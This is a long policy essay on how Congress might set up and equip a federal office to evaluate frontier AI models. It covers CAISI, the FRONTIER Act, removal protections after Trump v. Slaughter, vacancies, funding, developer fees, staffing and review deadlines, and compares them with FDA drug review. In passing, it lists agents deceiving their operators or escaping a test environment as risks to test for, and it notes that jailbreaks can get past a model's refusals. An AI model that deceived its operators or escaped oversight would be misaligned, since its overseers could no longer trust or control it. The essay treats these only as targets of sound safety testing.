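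A specialist can understand the tests and work on them full time, and can't plausibly blame other duties for neglecting them. But a specialist's findings are easy to ignore. Like CAISI, Britain's AI Security Institute has no direct regulatory powers, yet Transformer judges it more influential, partly because its staff have close ties to the rest of government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the Prime Minister's AI adviser. A statute can't create that kind of influence, because it depends on the people involved.

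A law can split the job without recreating the problem of many hands, as long as each person has a separate task. The specialist would evaluate the model and sign the finding. The secretary would decide whether to restrict the model, and would have to answer the finding in writing within a fixed number of days. The specialist would then be responsible for a poor test, and the written answer would show if the secretary had ignored a good one. The split would fail if the law required them to do either job jointly, or if the secretary could edit the finding before anyone else saw it.

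### Which department

Commerce has the strongest practical claim to the role. It already employs CAISI's testers, whom Transformer ranks among the best technical talent in Washington, and it administers export controls. But its main mission is economic growth, and a safety finding that delays an American company's launch works against that mission. Transformer's sources say some lawmakers have therefore considered moving CAISI to Energy, War or State.

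The Energy Department's national laboratories have long experience of weapons work, which makes them a good place to test whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon. The department also has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, which is useful but makes it a partner of the companies it would be judging.

Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency helps protect power grids, banks and other systems that a model might attack. In November 2026, it was poorly placed to take on a new duty. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* reports that senators were questioning the nominee to lead the agency about proposed cuts to its budget and staff.

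The intelligence agencies have wanted a larger role in evaluating models, according to a Washington Post report cited in Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI*. They know what foreign hackers can already do, so they can judge whether a model would give those hackers new abilities. But most of their findings would probably stay classified, as under the American AI Security Act. The NSA also breaks into foreign networks, so it might see a model's hacking skill as something to use. The War Department has a similar conflict of interest because it buys models, and the government put Anthropic on a national security blacklist after the company refused to allow certain military uses.

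No department is equally good at every kind of test, as an aide to the Senate Commerce Committee's Democrats pointed out in Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Testing whether a model can help design a biological or nuclear weapon may need national security expertise, while outside groups may be better at testing whether agents deceive their operators or escape a test environment.

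This favors an official at Commerce who can commission classified tests from Energy's laboratories and the NSA but signs the overall finding alone. If a laboratory is late, the official should have to publish the finding without its results and say what is missing. Otherwise the other departments could hold up the evaluation by not replying.

### A secretary's choice or Senate confirmation

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce alone appoint the Under Secretary, without Senate confirmation. This is fast, and it spares technical experts a process that many would rather avoid. But the official would owe the job only to the Secretary and would know the Secretary's views.

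If the job requires Senate confirmation, senators can ask a nominee under oath whether she would publish an unwelcome result, and can remind her of the answer later. A confirmed official also ranks higher in Washington, which might have helped Fall.

Senate confirmation is an unreliable test of competence. Senators questioned Sean Cairncross's lack of cyber experience when the President nominated him as National Cyber Director, but the Senate confirmed him. The White House replaced him in November 2026. A person familiar with the decision told the Wall Street Journal, in a report carried by the Hindustan Times, that the President thought Cairncross lacked the credentials to do the job effectively.

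Requiring Senate confirmation can also leave the post empty. From January 2027 a Democratic Senate will consider a Republican President's nominees, and the two may disagree strongly about what an AI safety official is for. The President might nominate someone the Senate won't accept, or nobody. Confirmation is still worth requiring for an official who can compel companies to hand over models, but only if the law also designates someone to do the work while the post is empty.

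Being appointed by a secretary doesn't protect the official from removal by the White House either. In April 2026, the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he began leading CAISI. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic.

### One head or a commission

A commission has several members, often from both parties and with overlapping terms. It can keep some of its expertise when one member leaves, and a minority member can publish a dissent. The case for a single head dates back to at least 1788, when Alexander Hamilton wrote in *The Federalist* that having more than one executive "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility". The Supreme Court quoted that line with approval in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026).

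For most of the last century commissions also had a legal advantage. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935) the Supreme Court let Congress forbid the President to remove FTC commissioners except for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020) it refused to allow the same protection for an agency with a single head. It struck down the rule that the President could remove the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's director, who had a five-year term, only for cause, but it left the agency in place. A drafter who wanted a regulator that the President could not fire at will therefore had to choose a commission.

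The Supreme Court ruled out that option in *Slaughter*, decided six to three on June 29, 2026. President Trump had fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners in March 2025 without citing any of the statutory grounds for removal. The Court upheld the firings and overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. It reasoned that the FTC's powers to write binding rules, decide cases and sue companies are executive, and that the President must be able to remove the people who use them.

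On the same day, the Court ruled for a Federal Reserve governor whom the President had tried to remove. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes that ruling as narrow because it rested on the administration's failure to let her argue her case first. The Court upheld the governors' protection from removal because of the Federal Reserve's "distinct historical tradition", according to *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (Congressional Research Service, 2026), but a new AI office could not claim such a tradition.

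A President who can fire a commission's minority-party members can leave only his own party's members on it, as happened at the FTC. Congress could require a quorum, or a supermajority that needs at least one minority-party vote. The Congressional Research Service lists both options but warns that such rules can slow an agency or stop it from acting. A President could break the quorum by emptying enough seats, and the commission then couldn't vote to finish an evaluation in 45 days. For a duty with short deadlines, an agency with a single head is now the better choice.

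### What independence a law can still give

*Slaughter* left two possible ways to protect the official from removal. One applies to "inferior officers", who work under a presidential appointee. The Court has twice allowed Congress to restrict the removal of some inferior officers appointed by a department head or a court. An official appointed by the Secretary of Commerce might qualify, which is an argument against requiring Senate confirmation. But the Congressional Research Service thinks *Slaughter* may have put those precedents in doubt, so a drafter should not make the rest of the law depend on them.

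The other option is to give the official very little power. The Court noted that powers "of an investigative and informative nature" may only assist Congress and might not be executive. An official who tested only what companies volunteered, and then reported to Congress, could argue for job protection on that basis. If the law let the official demand a model or penalize a company, that argument would probably fail. Congress would therefore have to give up the official's power to get access in return for a chance of job security, which is worth less than access.

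There are weaker protections that don't limit the President's power to remove the official:

- **Direct reporting.** The National Taxpayer Advocate, an official inside the Internal Revenue Service, must by law send reports to Congress without prior review by the Treasury or the White House budget office. The same rule would have made it much harder to stop CAISI's reports in June. Presidents have long objected to such rules as interference with their supervision of subordinates, and *Slaughter* gives them a stronger argument.

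- **Qualifications.** After Hurricane Katrina, Congress required the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to have knowledge of emergency management and at least five years of executive experience. An AI law could require experience in testing software or weapons. It should apply the requirement to temporary heads too, because David Richardson, who ran FEMA for part of 2025 without a Senate vote, had no background in emergency management.

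- **Notice of removal.** The President must give Congress 30 days' notice, with reasons, before removing an inspector general, the internal watchdog of a federal agency. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them without it. A federal judge later found that this broke the law but did not reinstate them. Notice can make a removal more embarrassing, but it won't stop a President who is willing to be embarrassed.

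- **Fixed procedure.** The Congressional Research Service points out that the Court has never questioned general procedural rules for how agencies do their work. A law could therefore require the official to sign and date a finding before showing it to the Secretary or the White House. Lerner and Tetlock's review supports this order, since people who don't yet know what their audience wants have less to conform to. In practice the official will often be able to guess.

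Of these, direct reporting and fixed procedure seem the most useful, because they leave evidence even if the President then fires the official.

### Keeping the duty alive when the post is empty

Anne Joseph O'Connell, a law professor who studies federal appointments, argued in *Vacant Offices* (2009) that long vacancies in top jobs lead to inaction, confused staff and weaker accountability. In *Actings* (2020), she viewed acting officials more favorably than many critics do. They keep agencies running, and some know the work better than the permanent appointee would. But an acting head may lack the standing to start something difficult or refuse a superior's instruction, and a safety official may need to do both.

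CAISI had three leaders in about four months. After Burns's four days in the job, Fall took over in April and resigned three months later, and the Commerce Department gave no reason. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026) reports that Raman became acting director while still leading the Commerce office that oversees CAISI. He was therefore supervising himself. An official who stays three months could oversee two full 45-day evaluations but would probably leave before the annual report was due.

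Turnover also leaves fewer officials who can explain past decisions. Cairncross had helped lead the response to Mythos and had implemented the June executive order. By the time the White House replaced him, Fall had left CAISI, and Stephen Miller had succeeded Wiles as chief of staff. If a committee asks in January 2027 why the government restricted Fable 5, several of the people involved will be gone, and the committee will have no signed finding from any of them.

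The Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998 covers vacancies in posts that need Senate confirmation. It usually lets an acting official serve for 210 days, with extensions while a nomination is pending. After that, if a statute gives a duty to the empty office alone, only the head of the agency may perform it. So if a mandate assigns evaluations to the Director alone, the Secretary could become the only person who can lawfully sign them. The Act does not cover posts that a secretary fills alone, so for those posts the mandate has to supply its own rule for vacancies.

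Three more invented sentences would do most of the work:

> (6) The Secretary shall appoint a Deputy Director from the career staff. When the office of Director is vacant, the Deputy Director shall perform all of the Director's duties under this Act, notwithstanding the Federal Vacancies Reform Act.
>
> (7) If both offices are vacant, the Secretary shall perform those duties personally. A vacancy does not extend any deadline.
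>
> (8) Within 10 days of a vacancy, the person performing the Director's duties shall send Congress a list of all unfinished evaluations and their due dates.

The last phrase of (6) matters if the post needs Senate confirmation. The law that created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said its deputy director would serve as acting director in the director's "absence or unavailability". When the director resigned in 2017, his deputy claimed the job, but President Trump appointed his budget director under the Vacancies Act, and a district judge declined to block the appointment. A drafter who wants the deputy to take over has to state that the Vacancies Act does not apply. Even then, the President may be able to remove the deputy, because *Slaughter* could also affect civil service protections, according to the Congressional Research Service.

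Sentence (7) gives the Secretary a reason to fill the posts, because otherwise the Secretary must personally sign technical findings and answer for late ones. But a Secretary who preferred weak evaluations could leave both posts empty and write the evaluations personally. Congress could limit this risk by requiring the Secretary to adopt the career staff's test results unchanged and attach any disagreement separately.

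## Giving the official access, staff and money

Suppose Congress has enacted sentences (1) to (8), and a developer gives the Director a web login to its new model. The model refuses most of the dangerous requests that her two available evaluators try, so they cannot tell what it would do for someone who got past the refusals. Neither evaluator has a security clearance, so the NSA cannot show them its tests. On day 45 the Director can sign a finding based on little evidence or admit that she is late. Congress can hold her responsible in either case, but it has learned very little about the model.

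The point of the mandate was to leave the Director without an excuse for inadequate testing, but by Thompson's standard she would have a very good one if she had only two evaluators and a login.

### What she needs from the developer

Evaluators need access to the model early enough for their findings to affect its release. Voluntary agreements can provide this. CAISI has agreements with five developers, and Britain's AI Security Institute, which also cannot demand a model, accomplishes a lot with the access that companies give it. Transformer found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses discovered by the British institute and none by CAISI. CAISI may have found flaws that the companies fixed without crediting it. But the British institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, which suggests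 that CAISI most urgently needs more people.

Evaluators also need a version of the model with the safeguards off. When a model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, the evaluator can't tell whether it lacks the ability or its safeguards are blocking the answer. The difference matters as soon as someone finds a jailbreak or steals the weights. A developer may agree to provide this version, but it has reason to hesitate, because this is the version it would least want leaked.

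Evaluators can use information about training to check whether the model has already seen their test questions. They can also learn which new abilities the developer tried to build in, which it is sensible to test first. Companies guard this information from competitors and may not want to put it in a government file.

Time and computing power are harder to judge from outside. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, explains that a model's performance depends on its "scaffolding", the software and instructions around it, so evaluators have to try many setups to find out the most the model can do. They also have to read hundreds of pages of its reasoning to see whether it solved a problem properly, used brute force, or failed because the question was faulty. If the model runs on the developer's computers, the developer decides how many attempts evaluators get.

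A voluntary agreement could cover everything on this list as long as the developer wants to stay on good terms with the government. Outsiders cannot check how much the current agreements cover. According to Transformer, the Commerce Department removed its description of the agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft from its website in May without explanation. Legal power matters when a developer refuses, or is racing a competitor and offers ten days instead of 45, and that developer may well have the model that most needs testing.

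Two more invented sentences would supply that power:

> (9) Before a covered release, the developer shall give the Director the model, a version with its safeguards removed, a description of its training, the developer's own test results, and enough computing to run the Director's tests.
>
> (10) The 45 days begin when the Director has everything listed in sentence (9), and the developer may not release the model until the 45 days end or the Director finishes. If the Director does not say within 5 days what is missing, the submission counts as complete.

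Under (10), a developer that withholds access delays its own launch. The five-day limit stops the Director from gaining time by finding on day 40 that a document is missing. Both sentences would still need a fine to enforce them.

### What she needs from the government

Besides legal power over developers, the Director needs things that only the government can provide. IFP expects CAISI to develop tests for chemical, biological and nuclear risks with the Energy and Homeland Security departments, which have the specialists. Such cooperation can fail even in an emergency. According to IFP, Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency still had no access to Mythos weeks after its release. The law should therefore let the Director share a model with the agencies that help test it. Her staff will need security clearances, as well as rooms and networks secure enough for classified tests and for a model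 that foreign intelligence services would like to steal.

Hiring may be the hardest part. IFP's cost model uses a salary of $195,200 for each technical employee, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington in 2025, or about $350,000 with other employment costs included. Senior researchers would need more than the scale allows, and a new office may lack the special hiring powers needed to pay it. The June draft would have let CAISI pay technical experts above the scale. H.R. 9363, Obernolte's separate bill on the center, caps how many "critical technical experts" it may hire. Roll Call reported that he offered an amendment to lift the cap and then withdrew it.

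Kratsios, the President's science adviser, told a House hearing in July that the center should recruit people for "tours of duty", since they could easily earn more in the private sector. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that he also supported more money for the center. The BRIDGE AI Act would similarly bring specialists from national laboratories, universities and companies into Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency under a pilot program, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*.

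Short tours bring in people who know how developers currently build and test models. But an evaluator who hopes to return to a developer in two years may be reluctant to embarrass it, and one who has just left a developer shouldn't judge its models. If an office has ten staff and most experienced candidates come from a few companies, a couple of recusals could leave nobody to lead a review. The office also loses these people when their tours end. Transformer cited Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI alignment lead, as an example of CAISI's technical talent, and he left soon afterwards.

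### What the work would cost

CAISI's budget is easy to overstate, because bills and officials mention several larger sums that it cannot spend.

| Amount a year | What it is | Can CAISI spend it? |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Appropriation for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two years before | Yes |
| About $15 million | That appropriation plus half of a $10 million loan from the federal Technology Modernization Fund | Yes, but the loan covered only fiscal 2025 and 2026 |
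| $20 million | Authorization in H.R. 9363 | Only if the bill passes and Congress then appropriates the money |
| $26 million | IFP's estimate for a "limited" center | No |
| $27 million | The President's request for fiscal 2027 | Only if Congress appropriates it |
| $84 million | IFP's estimate for an "equipped" center | No |
| $100 million | Authorization in the June draft for fiscal 2027 to 2029 | No, since nobody introduced the draft as a bill |

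IFP's limited center could run basic tests on new American and foreign models and write some baseline standards. The equipped center could do everything the administration asked of CAISI in its July 2025 *AI Action Plan*. Of the $84 million, $24.6 million would go to developing tests and standards, and $13.7 million to running the tests and following AI progress in general. Another $10.2 million would pay for sharing findings and working with industry and foreign governments, and $3.5 million for bringing outside expertise into government. The remaining $32 million would cover managers, support staff, contractors and computing.

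IFP wants Congress to give CAISI more money, so it isn't a neutral source. But it based its figures partly on staffing at similar organizations, and the British institute's budget is almost six times CAISI's, or close to $90 million. IFP also calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million to match the share of government spending that Britain devotes to its institute. That comparison is less useful, because testing a model doesn't cost more in a country with a bigger government.

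The computing share looks low. IFP sets it at 8% of the cost of staff and overhead, or under $6 million of the $84 million. That might be enough if developers let evaluators use their machines for free, as sentence (9) requires. Costs may also rise. Nat Purser, whose institute supports mandatory audits for frontier developers, says in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that more powerful models are harder to oversee.

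More importantly, IFP priced only the work the administration had given CAISI, which did not include a duty to test every covered release within 45 days. A mandate might cost less if Congress dropped the diplomacy and standards work, or more if releases came quickly. Obernolte estimates close to $100 million a year, though he has said that nobody can yet know the right figure.

### Authorized and appropriated money

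An authorization is a law that creates or continues a program and often sets how much Congress may spend on it. An appropriation is a separate law that lets the agency spend the money. Congress can authorize $100 million and appropriate $10 million, or nothing. The June draft's $100 million was only an authorization, so the Director would still have had to persuade Congress to appropriate the money every year.

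Even authorizing the money was difficult. When the House Science Committee took up H.R. 9363, Obernolte offered an amendment to raise the amount from $20 million to $100 million, then withdrew it, saying the right number wasn't clear. Transformer's sources cited a House rule that caps bills like this one at an amount set by the Appropriations Committee, in this case $20 million.

For fiscal 2027 the President requested $27 million for CAISI and a $993 million cut to NIST, its parent agency. FedScoop's *White House sets $75.7B topline IT budget for fiscal 2027* reports that Congress largely ignored earlier proposals to cut NIST. On November 12, six weeks into that fiscal year, the bill funding the Commerce Department was still a draft at the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026).

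If Congress provides too little money, the department's leaders could move some from NIST's research account of about $1.1 billion, roughly 70% of which IFP considers flexible. They could also ask other agencies to lend staff or pay for evaluations, though IFP thinks such stopgaps would not sustain even its limited center. These options all depend on leaders who want the tests done, and a Secretary who wanted to avoid an unwelcome finding could decline to move the money.

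A mandate can't force a future Congress to appropriate anything. It can make the shortage visible before it becomes an excuse:

> (11) By February 1 of each year, the Director shall tell Congress how many evaluations the office can complete with its current staff and money, how many it expects to be required to complete, and how much it would cost to complete the rest.

### Whether the FRONTIER Act equips its official

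Critics of the FRONTIER Act say it barely creates its Under Secretary's office. As introduced, the bill authorizes no money or special hiring powers, and it allows fees only to offset the cost of handling large developers' disclosure statements. By contrast, the House Science Committee's version of H.R. 9363 (2026) has a full section establishing CAISI and gives 60 days to set it up. It also places the center under a different official, the Under Secretary for Standards and Innovation.

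The lack of an existing office matters most in the first six months. All three sets of rules need public notice and comment, according to the summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), and the 180 days allowed for them start at enactment, when there is no Under Secretary. That deadline would be hard for an established regulator to meet, and here the Secretary must first find an Under Secretary, who must then hire staff, write and publish the proposed rules, read the comments and issue final versions.

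Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, calls the act the most promising proposal yet for governing frontier AI. He argues that the government doesn't need to employ all the experts itself. Licensed private assessors could recruit former AI company engineers and insurance industry veterans, and would compete on the quality of their work. Keeping technical standards out of the statute would let assessors change their methods as models change. King still wants Congress to "invest heavily" in CAISI, which could supply shared testing methods while other officials handled licensing and enforcement.

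The disagreement is about how much expertise licensing takes, and the bill's text supports the critics. The version in the U.S. House of Representatives requires the Under Secretary to find, before licensing an assessor, that "every element" of the assessor's plan is adequate to ensure acceptable mitigation of catastrophic risk. The Under Secretary must also revoke the license if new technology makes the assessor's methods obsolete. Nobody can make either finding without understanding the tests about as well as the people who run them. The bill provides for expert panels to advise on licenses, which would help, but someone in the office would still have to be able to tell when a panel was wrong.

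King's answer, a well-funded CAISI alongside the Under Secretary, is a good one if such a CAISI exists, but that requires a second bill and an appropriation, and the Under Secretary would also need a reason to consult it. The official and the testers may be in separate bills partly because of House procedure. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the sponsors split the June draft into 11 bills because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees. Obernolte said in September that the bills could be recombined for a vote in December. That would put the official and the testers in one law, though H.R. 9363's $20 million would still be for CAISI.

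Trahan's November revision at least provides for an office, but neither Lau and colleagues nor Broadband Breakfast mentions money or hiring powers for it. Once the text is published, readers can check for funding by searching for "authorized to be appropriated".

### Whether developers should pay

Fees would make AI companies pay for the work their models create, as drug makers already pay for federal review of their products. The money would grow with the industry, and a cut in congressional appropriations would do less damage. The companies could afford the fees. If developers split the whole $84 million evenly across two dozen releases a year, they would pay $3.5 million per release. A company that just meets the FRONTIER Act's spending threshold for a "very large" developer spends about a thousand times that in a year.

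The main objection to fees is that an office that relies on them may start to treat the companies as customers. The companies would have grounds to ask for faster reviews and perhaps for a say in how the office works. Congress might also cut the office's appropriation as the fees came in, which would leave it with no more money than before and more dependent on the companies.

An annual fee avoids two problems with charging for each release. A charge for each release gives developers a reason to call a new model a minor update, since that would avoid both the review and the charge. The money would also arrive with the model, months after the Director should have hired the evaluators. The annual fee should be based on development spending rather than revenue because, as King points out, a research company could spend well over $10 billion before it sells anything.

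Collecting a fee doesn't entitle an agency to spend it. Section 3302 of title 31 of the US Code generally sends money that agencies collect to the Treasury, so a law has to make an exception. The Senate's draft for fiscal 2027 does this for the International Trade Administration, which could keep $12 million in fees "notwithstanding section 3302". An AI law could say:

> (12) Each developer of a frontier model shall pay an annual fee based on its spending on AI development. The Director may keep the fees and spend them on evaluations without further appropriation, notwithstanding section 3302 of title 31, United States Code.

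The words "without further appropriation" let the Director spend the fees without Congress having to approve the money again. This protects the Director from a hostile committee, but it also makes it harder for Congress to control a bad Director. A reasonable compromise is to pay the permanent staff from appropriations and use the fees for computing and extra evaluators.

### A capacity example

The number of evaluators depends on how many reviews overlap. The figures in this example are invented, except for the cost of an employee.

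Suppose developers make 24 covered releases a year and each review takes 30 days. On average, about two reviews would be under way at any time (24 × 30/365). With five evaluators on each review, the office would need about ten evaluators. If each review took the 45 days in sentence (3), it would need about fifteen.

An office of ten could handle two reviews at once, which would often be too few. If releases fell at random through the year, three or more 30-day reviews would overlap about a third of the time. An office of twenty could handle four at once and would be short-staffed about 5% of the time.

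Real releases probably bunch more than that, because companies watch each other's launches. In June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Z.ai published GLM-5.2. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes OpenAI's limited rollout of GPT-5.6 in the same month. If a busier month brought seven covered releases and all seven reviews overlapped, the office would need 35 people.

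If the office has only ten people and all seven models arrive on the same day, it can review two at a time and will finish the last one on day 120. Even if the American AI Security Act's extension to 60 days applies, the office will have finished only four reviews by the deadline, and the other three models could be released without one. A Director responsible for meeting the deadlines would be tempted to spread the ten people over all seven models instead, and so finish the reviews on time but do them poorly.

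Employing enough evaluators for the peak would take 35 people and cost about $16 million a year at IFP's rates for staff, overhead, contractors and computing, compared with $4.5 million for ten. The larger sum is slightly more than CAISI's entire budget for fiscal 2026, but less than a fifth of IFP's $84 million. In quiet months the extra evaluators could build tests, which IFP expects to cost more than running them. Finding 35 people willing to take the job would be harder than paying for them.

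Congress could narrow the trigger instead. The Director might give every covered model a short screening, and a full review only to those that showed a marked gain in a dangerous ability. If a third of the models went on to a full review, the staff needed for full reviews would fall to three or four people on average, and a month with seven releases would take ten to fifteen, plus the screeners. A short screening could miss an ability that appears only with the right scaffolding. Raising the computing threshold would also cut the workload, but models trained with less computing can be dangerous too.

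Twenty permanent evaluators and a screening step seem a fair starting point, along with specialists at the national laboratories whom the Director can call in when several releases come close together. Those specialists need security clearances in advance, because a background check can easily take longer than a 45-day review.

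## Setting deadlines and deciding what happens when they are missed

Even an office with twenty evaluators will sometimes receive more models than it can test in 45 days. When it misses the deadline, sentence (5) of the invented mandate lets the developer release the model while the Director writes to Congress. Some other rules may be better, but choosing one requires some knowledge of how often officials miss deadlines and what they do to avoid missing them.

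### How often agencies meet their deadlines

Federal agencies miss most of the deadlines that Congress sets for writing rules. They met only 26.99% of these deadlines in rulemakings from 1988 to 2003, according to *Agency Delay*, a 2018 guide by the Congressional Research Service. The standard study is Gersen and O'Connell's *Deadlines in Administrative Law* (2008).

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did about as badly. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office found that the EPA had missed the deadline for 256 of 338 actions under the Clean Air Act, or 76%. Mastrodimos (2023) calls delay a chronic problem and reports that federal agencies have missed more than 1,400 statutory deadlines.

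These counts do not separate rules issued a week late from rules issued five years late. The EPA had completed most of its Clean Air Act work by 2005. A late rule on air pollution can still do good for decades, but a late finding on a model may describe something that millions of people already use. Delays like the EPA's would therefore be much worse in an office that tests models.

Deadlines speed agencies up a little. The average rulemaking took 511 days, and a deadline shortened it by about 100 days. But Gersen and O'Connell point out that deadlines pull staff away from work without deadlines. A Director with 45 days for each evaluation and no deadline for building new tests would be tempted to put off building them, and the evaluations would get worse as models improved.

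Given these figures, the FRONTIER Act's deadline of 180 days for three sets of rules looks unrealistic. Even if the average were 100 days shorter, a single rule would take more than 400 days.

Agencies may miss deadlines partly because Congress can set them without funding the work. More than 600 of the EPA's rulemakings between 1987 and 2003 had statutory deadlines, more than at any other agency. A single 1984 waste law gave the EPA at least 44 deadlines.

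But evaluating a model differs from writing a rule, because an evaluator repeatedly makes the same kind of decision, each time about one product that a company is waiting to sell. The closest American example is drug review.

### The bargain behind drug review

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI writes that senior administration officials have considered mandatory AI rules modeled on those of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A company may not sell a new drug in the United States until the FDA approves it. In 1991 reviews took 33 months on average, and drug companies and patients complained.

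Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies paid fees that the FDA used to hire reviewers. In return, the FDA would aim to decide on 90% of applications by a target date and report its performance every year. The target for a standard drug was 12 months, which fell to 10 months in 1997. The target was 6 months for a "priority" drug, one that treats a disease with no satisfactory therapy or significantly improves on existing drugs. By 2001 the average review time had fallen to 19 months, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

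The average can exceed the target because a "decision" does not have to be an approval. If the FDA refuses an application on time and asks for more data, it has met its goal, but the company has to resubmit and go through another review.

The FDA's current agreement, which runs through September 2027, still sets a goal of making 90% of decisions within 10 months, or 6 months for priority drugs. For most wholly new drugs, those months are now counted from the end of a 60-day period in which the FDA checks that the application is complete enough to review. Sentence (10) gives the Director five days for the same check, which may be too short.

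No law requires the FDA to meet these goals, but if it kept missing them it would risk losing the fees that help pay its reviewers, because the fee program needs renewal every five years. In 2008 those fees paid for about half of the $680 million the agency planned to spend on reviewing new drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

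The FDA therefore had money tied to the work, a serious penalty for lateness, and permission to be late on one application in ten, all of which the EPA usually lacked. That permission let the FDA spend longer on a hard case and still meet its goal. If the Director had to complete 24 evaluations a year, a 90% goal would allow two late ones.

### Approvals just before the deadline

The bargain made reviews faster, but it may also have made some of them worse. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that 14% of the drugs approved shortly before the deadline later had a severe safety problem, compared with 3% of the others. They counted a drug as having such a problem if it received a "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on a drug label, or left the market for safety reasons.

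The FDA checked the data and found mistakes. Carpenter admitted that his team had left out four or five black-box warnings, but said the FDA had missed many too. He published his raw data and a 151-page memo. In the corrected figures, 15% of the 88 drugs approved near their deadlines had severe problems, compared with 5% of the 226 others.

These percentages amount to about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so correcting for a few missing warnings cut the ratio between the groups from almost 5:1 to 3:1.

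The follow-up, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), covered 1,034 new drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. It looked first at timing, estimating for each month of a review the chance that the FDA would approve a drug still waiting. Once priority drugs had a six-month deadline, that chance was about eight times as high in month six as in month four. By month eight it had fallen to about a twelfth of its peak.

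Priority drugs submitted before the 1992 law show no such peak. For standard drugs, the peak moved from month 12 to month 10 when the target did, although the fall just after month 10 was not statistically significant. This pattern is hard to explain by anything except the deadline.

The researchers then compared the later safety records of 337 drugs. They counted a drug as near-deadline if the FDA approved it in the deadline month or the month before. They adjusted for the disease each drug treated, the company's experience, the year, the drug's priority status and the number of earlier drugs for the same disease. Near-deadline drugs had 3.27 times the odds of a new black-box warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal.

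These estimates are very imprecise. The paper's standard errors imply ranges of roughly 1.2 to 8.7 for warnings and 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals.

One possible explanation is that reviewers rushed the end of the process. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff complained that they had too little time to consult outside advisers and that they hurried to finish drug labels. Carpenter and colleagues also found that advisory committees reviewed a smaller share of drugs after the deadlines began.

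Another explanation is that drugs with doubtful safety take longer to review, so more of them are still waiting when the deadline approaches. If that were the only reason, drugs approved after the deadline should have been at least as dangerous, and the study included those drugs in its comparison group. But the FDA didn't assign drugs to early or late approval at random, and statistical adjustment can't correct for a difference that nobody recorded.

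Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli reject the safety finding altogether. In *Time Enough for Safety*, they say the 2012 data contained clear errors and the analysis left out obvious confounding variables. After they corrected both, the link was "neither robust nor statistically significant". Nardinelli, the FDA economist who had answered the 2008 study, was defending his own agency, but the errors may still be real.

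The evidence that deadlines cause approvals to bunch is strong. The evidence that the bunched approvals were less safe is suggestive at best.

### What carries over to AI

The same bunching would probably happen with an AI official, who would have the same incentives. Everyone can see a missed deadline on the day it happens, but a poor evaluation may come to light only when somebody misuses the model, and perhaps not even then. A short-staffed Director would therefore rather do a poor evaluation than miss the deadline.

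The last days of a model evaluation also resemble the last weeks of a drug review, because that is when evaluators read transcripts, debate what a result means and ask outside experts to check it. A law could protect this time by requiring the Director to finish testing by day 35 and use the last ten days for review. That would leave less time for tests, but test results are of little use until someone interprets them.

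The FDA also has less reason to hurry once a drug review is late, because that review can no longer count toward the year's goal. The Director might reasonably leave late models until last for the same reason, so an AI law should require her to finish late evaluations and to report how many days late each one was.

The comparison with the FDA is weaker in other ways. By the time a drug reaches the FDA, the company has usually spent years on clinical trials, and reviewers mainly check the evidence from them. Model evaluators have to produce much of the evidence themselves within weeks, and may have to develop the tests first. Time pressure could therefore do more damage than it did at the FDA. Developers can also change a model every month, whereas a drug stays the same after approval.

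A developer can add safeguards to a model on its own servers within hours of learning about a problem, whereas a drug company can't do anything comparable for pills people have already swallowed. This makes it more reasonable to release some models before testing is complete.

The most important difference is that a drug stays off the market when its review misses the deadline, whereas under sentence (5) and the American AI Security Act, a model can be released even if its testing is late.

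### Release, hold or extend

If the official misses a deadline, a default rule can allow the model's release, delay it until the official finishes, or give the official one extension. Suppose an office has 24 reviews a year and 30 days for each. It finishes 18 on time, but three take 60 days and the other three take 90.

| Rule | Models released without a finished evaluation | Models delayed past day 30 | Total delay |
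|---|---|---|---|
| Release on day 30 | 6 | 0 | None |
| Hold until finished | 0 | 6 | 270 days |
| One 30-day extension, then release | 3 | 6 | 180 days |

With a release rule, six models, a quarter of the year's total, reach the public without a finished evaluation. These six are unlikely to be a random sample, because evaluators take longest over models with new abilities or ambiguous results. They may therefore include the models that most needed testing.

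The hold rule produces 24 finished evaluations. Three models wait an extra 30 days and three wait an extra 60, for a total of 270 days. Compared with releasing everything on day 30, this is an average of 45 days of delay for each additional finished evaluation. But these figures assume that the Director finishes the hardest cases by day 90. If those three took until day 180, the total would rise to 540 days, and a simple hold rule does nothing to prevent that.

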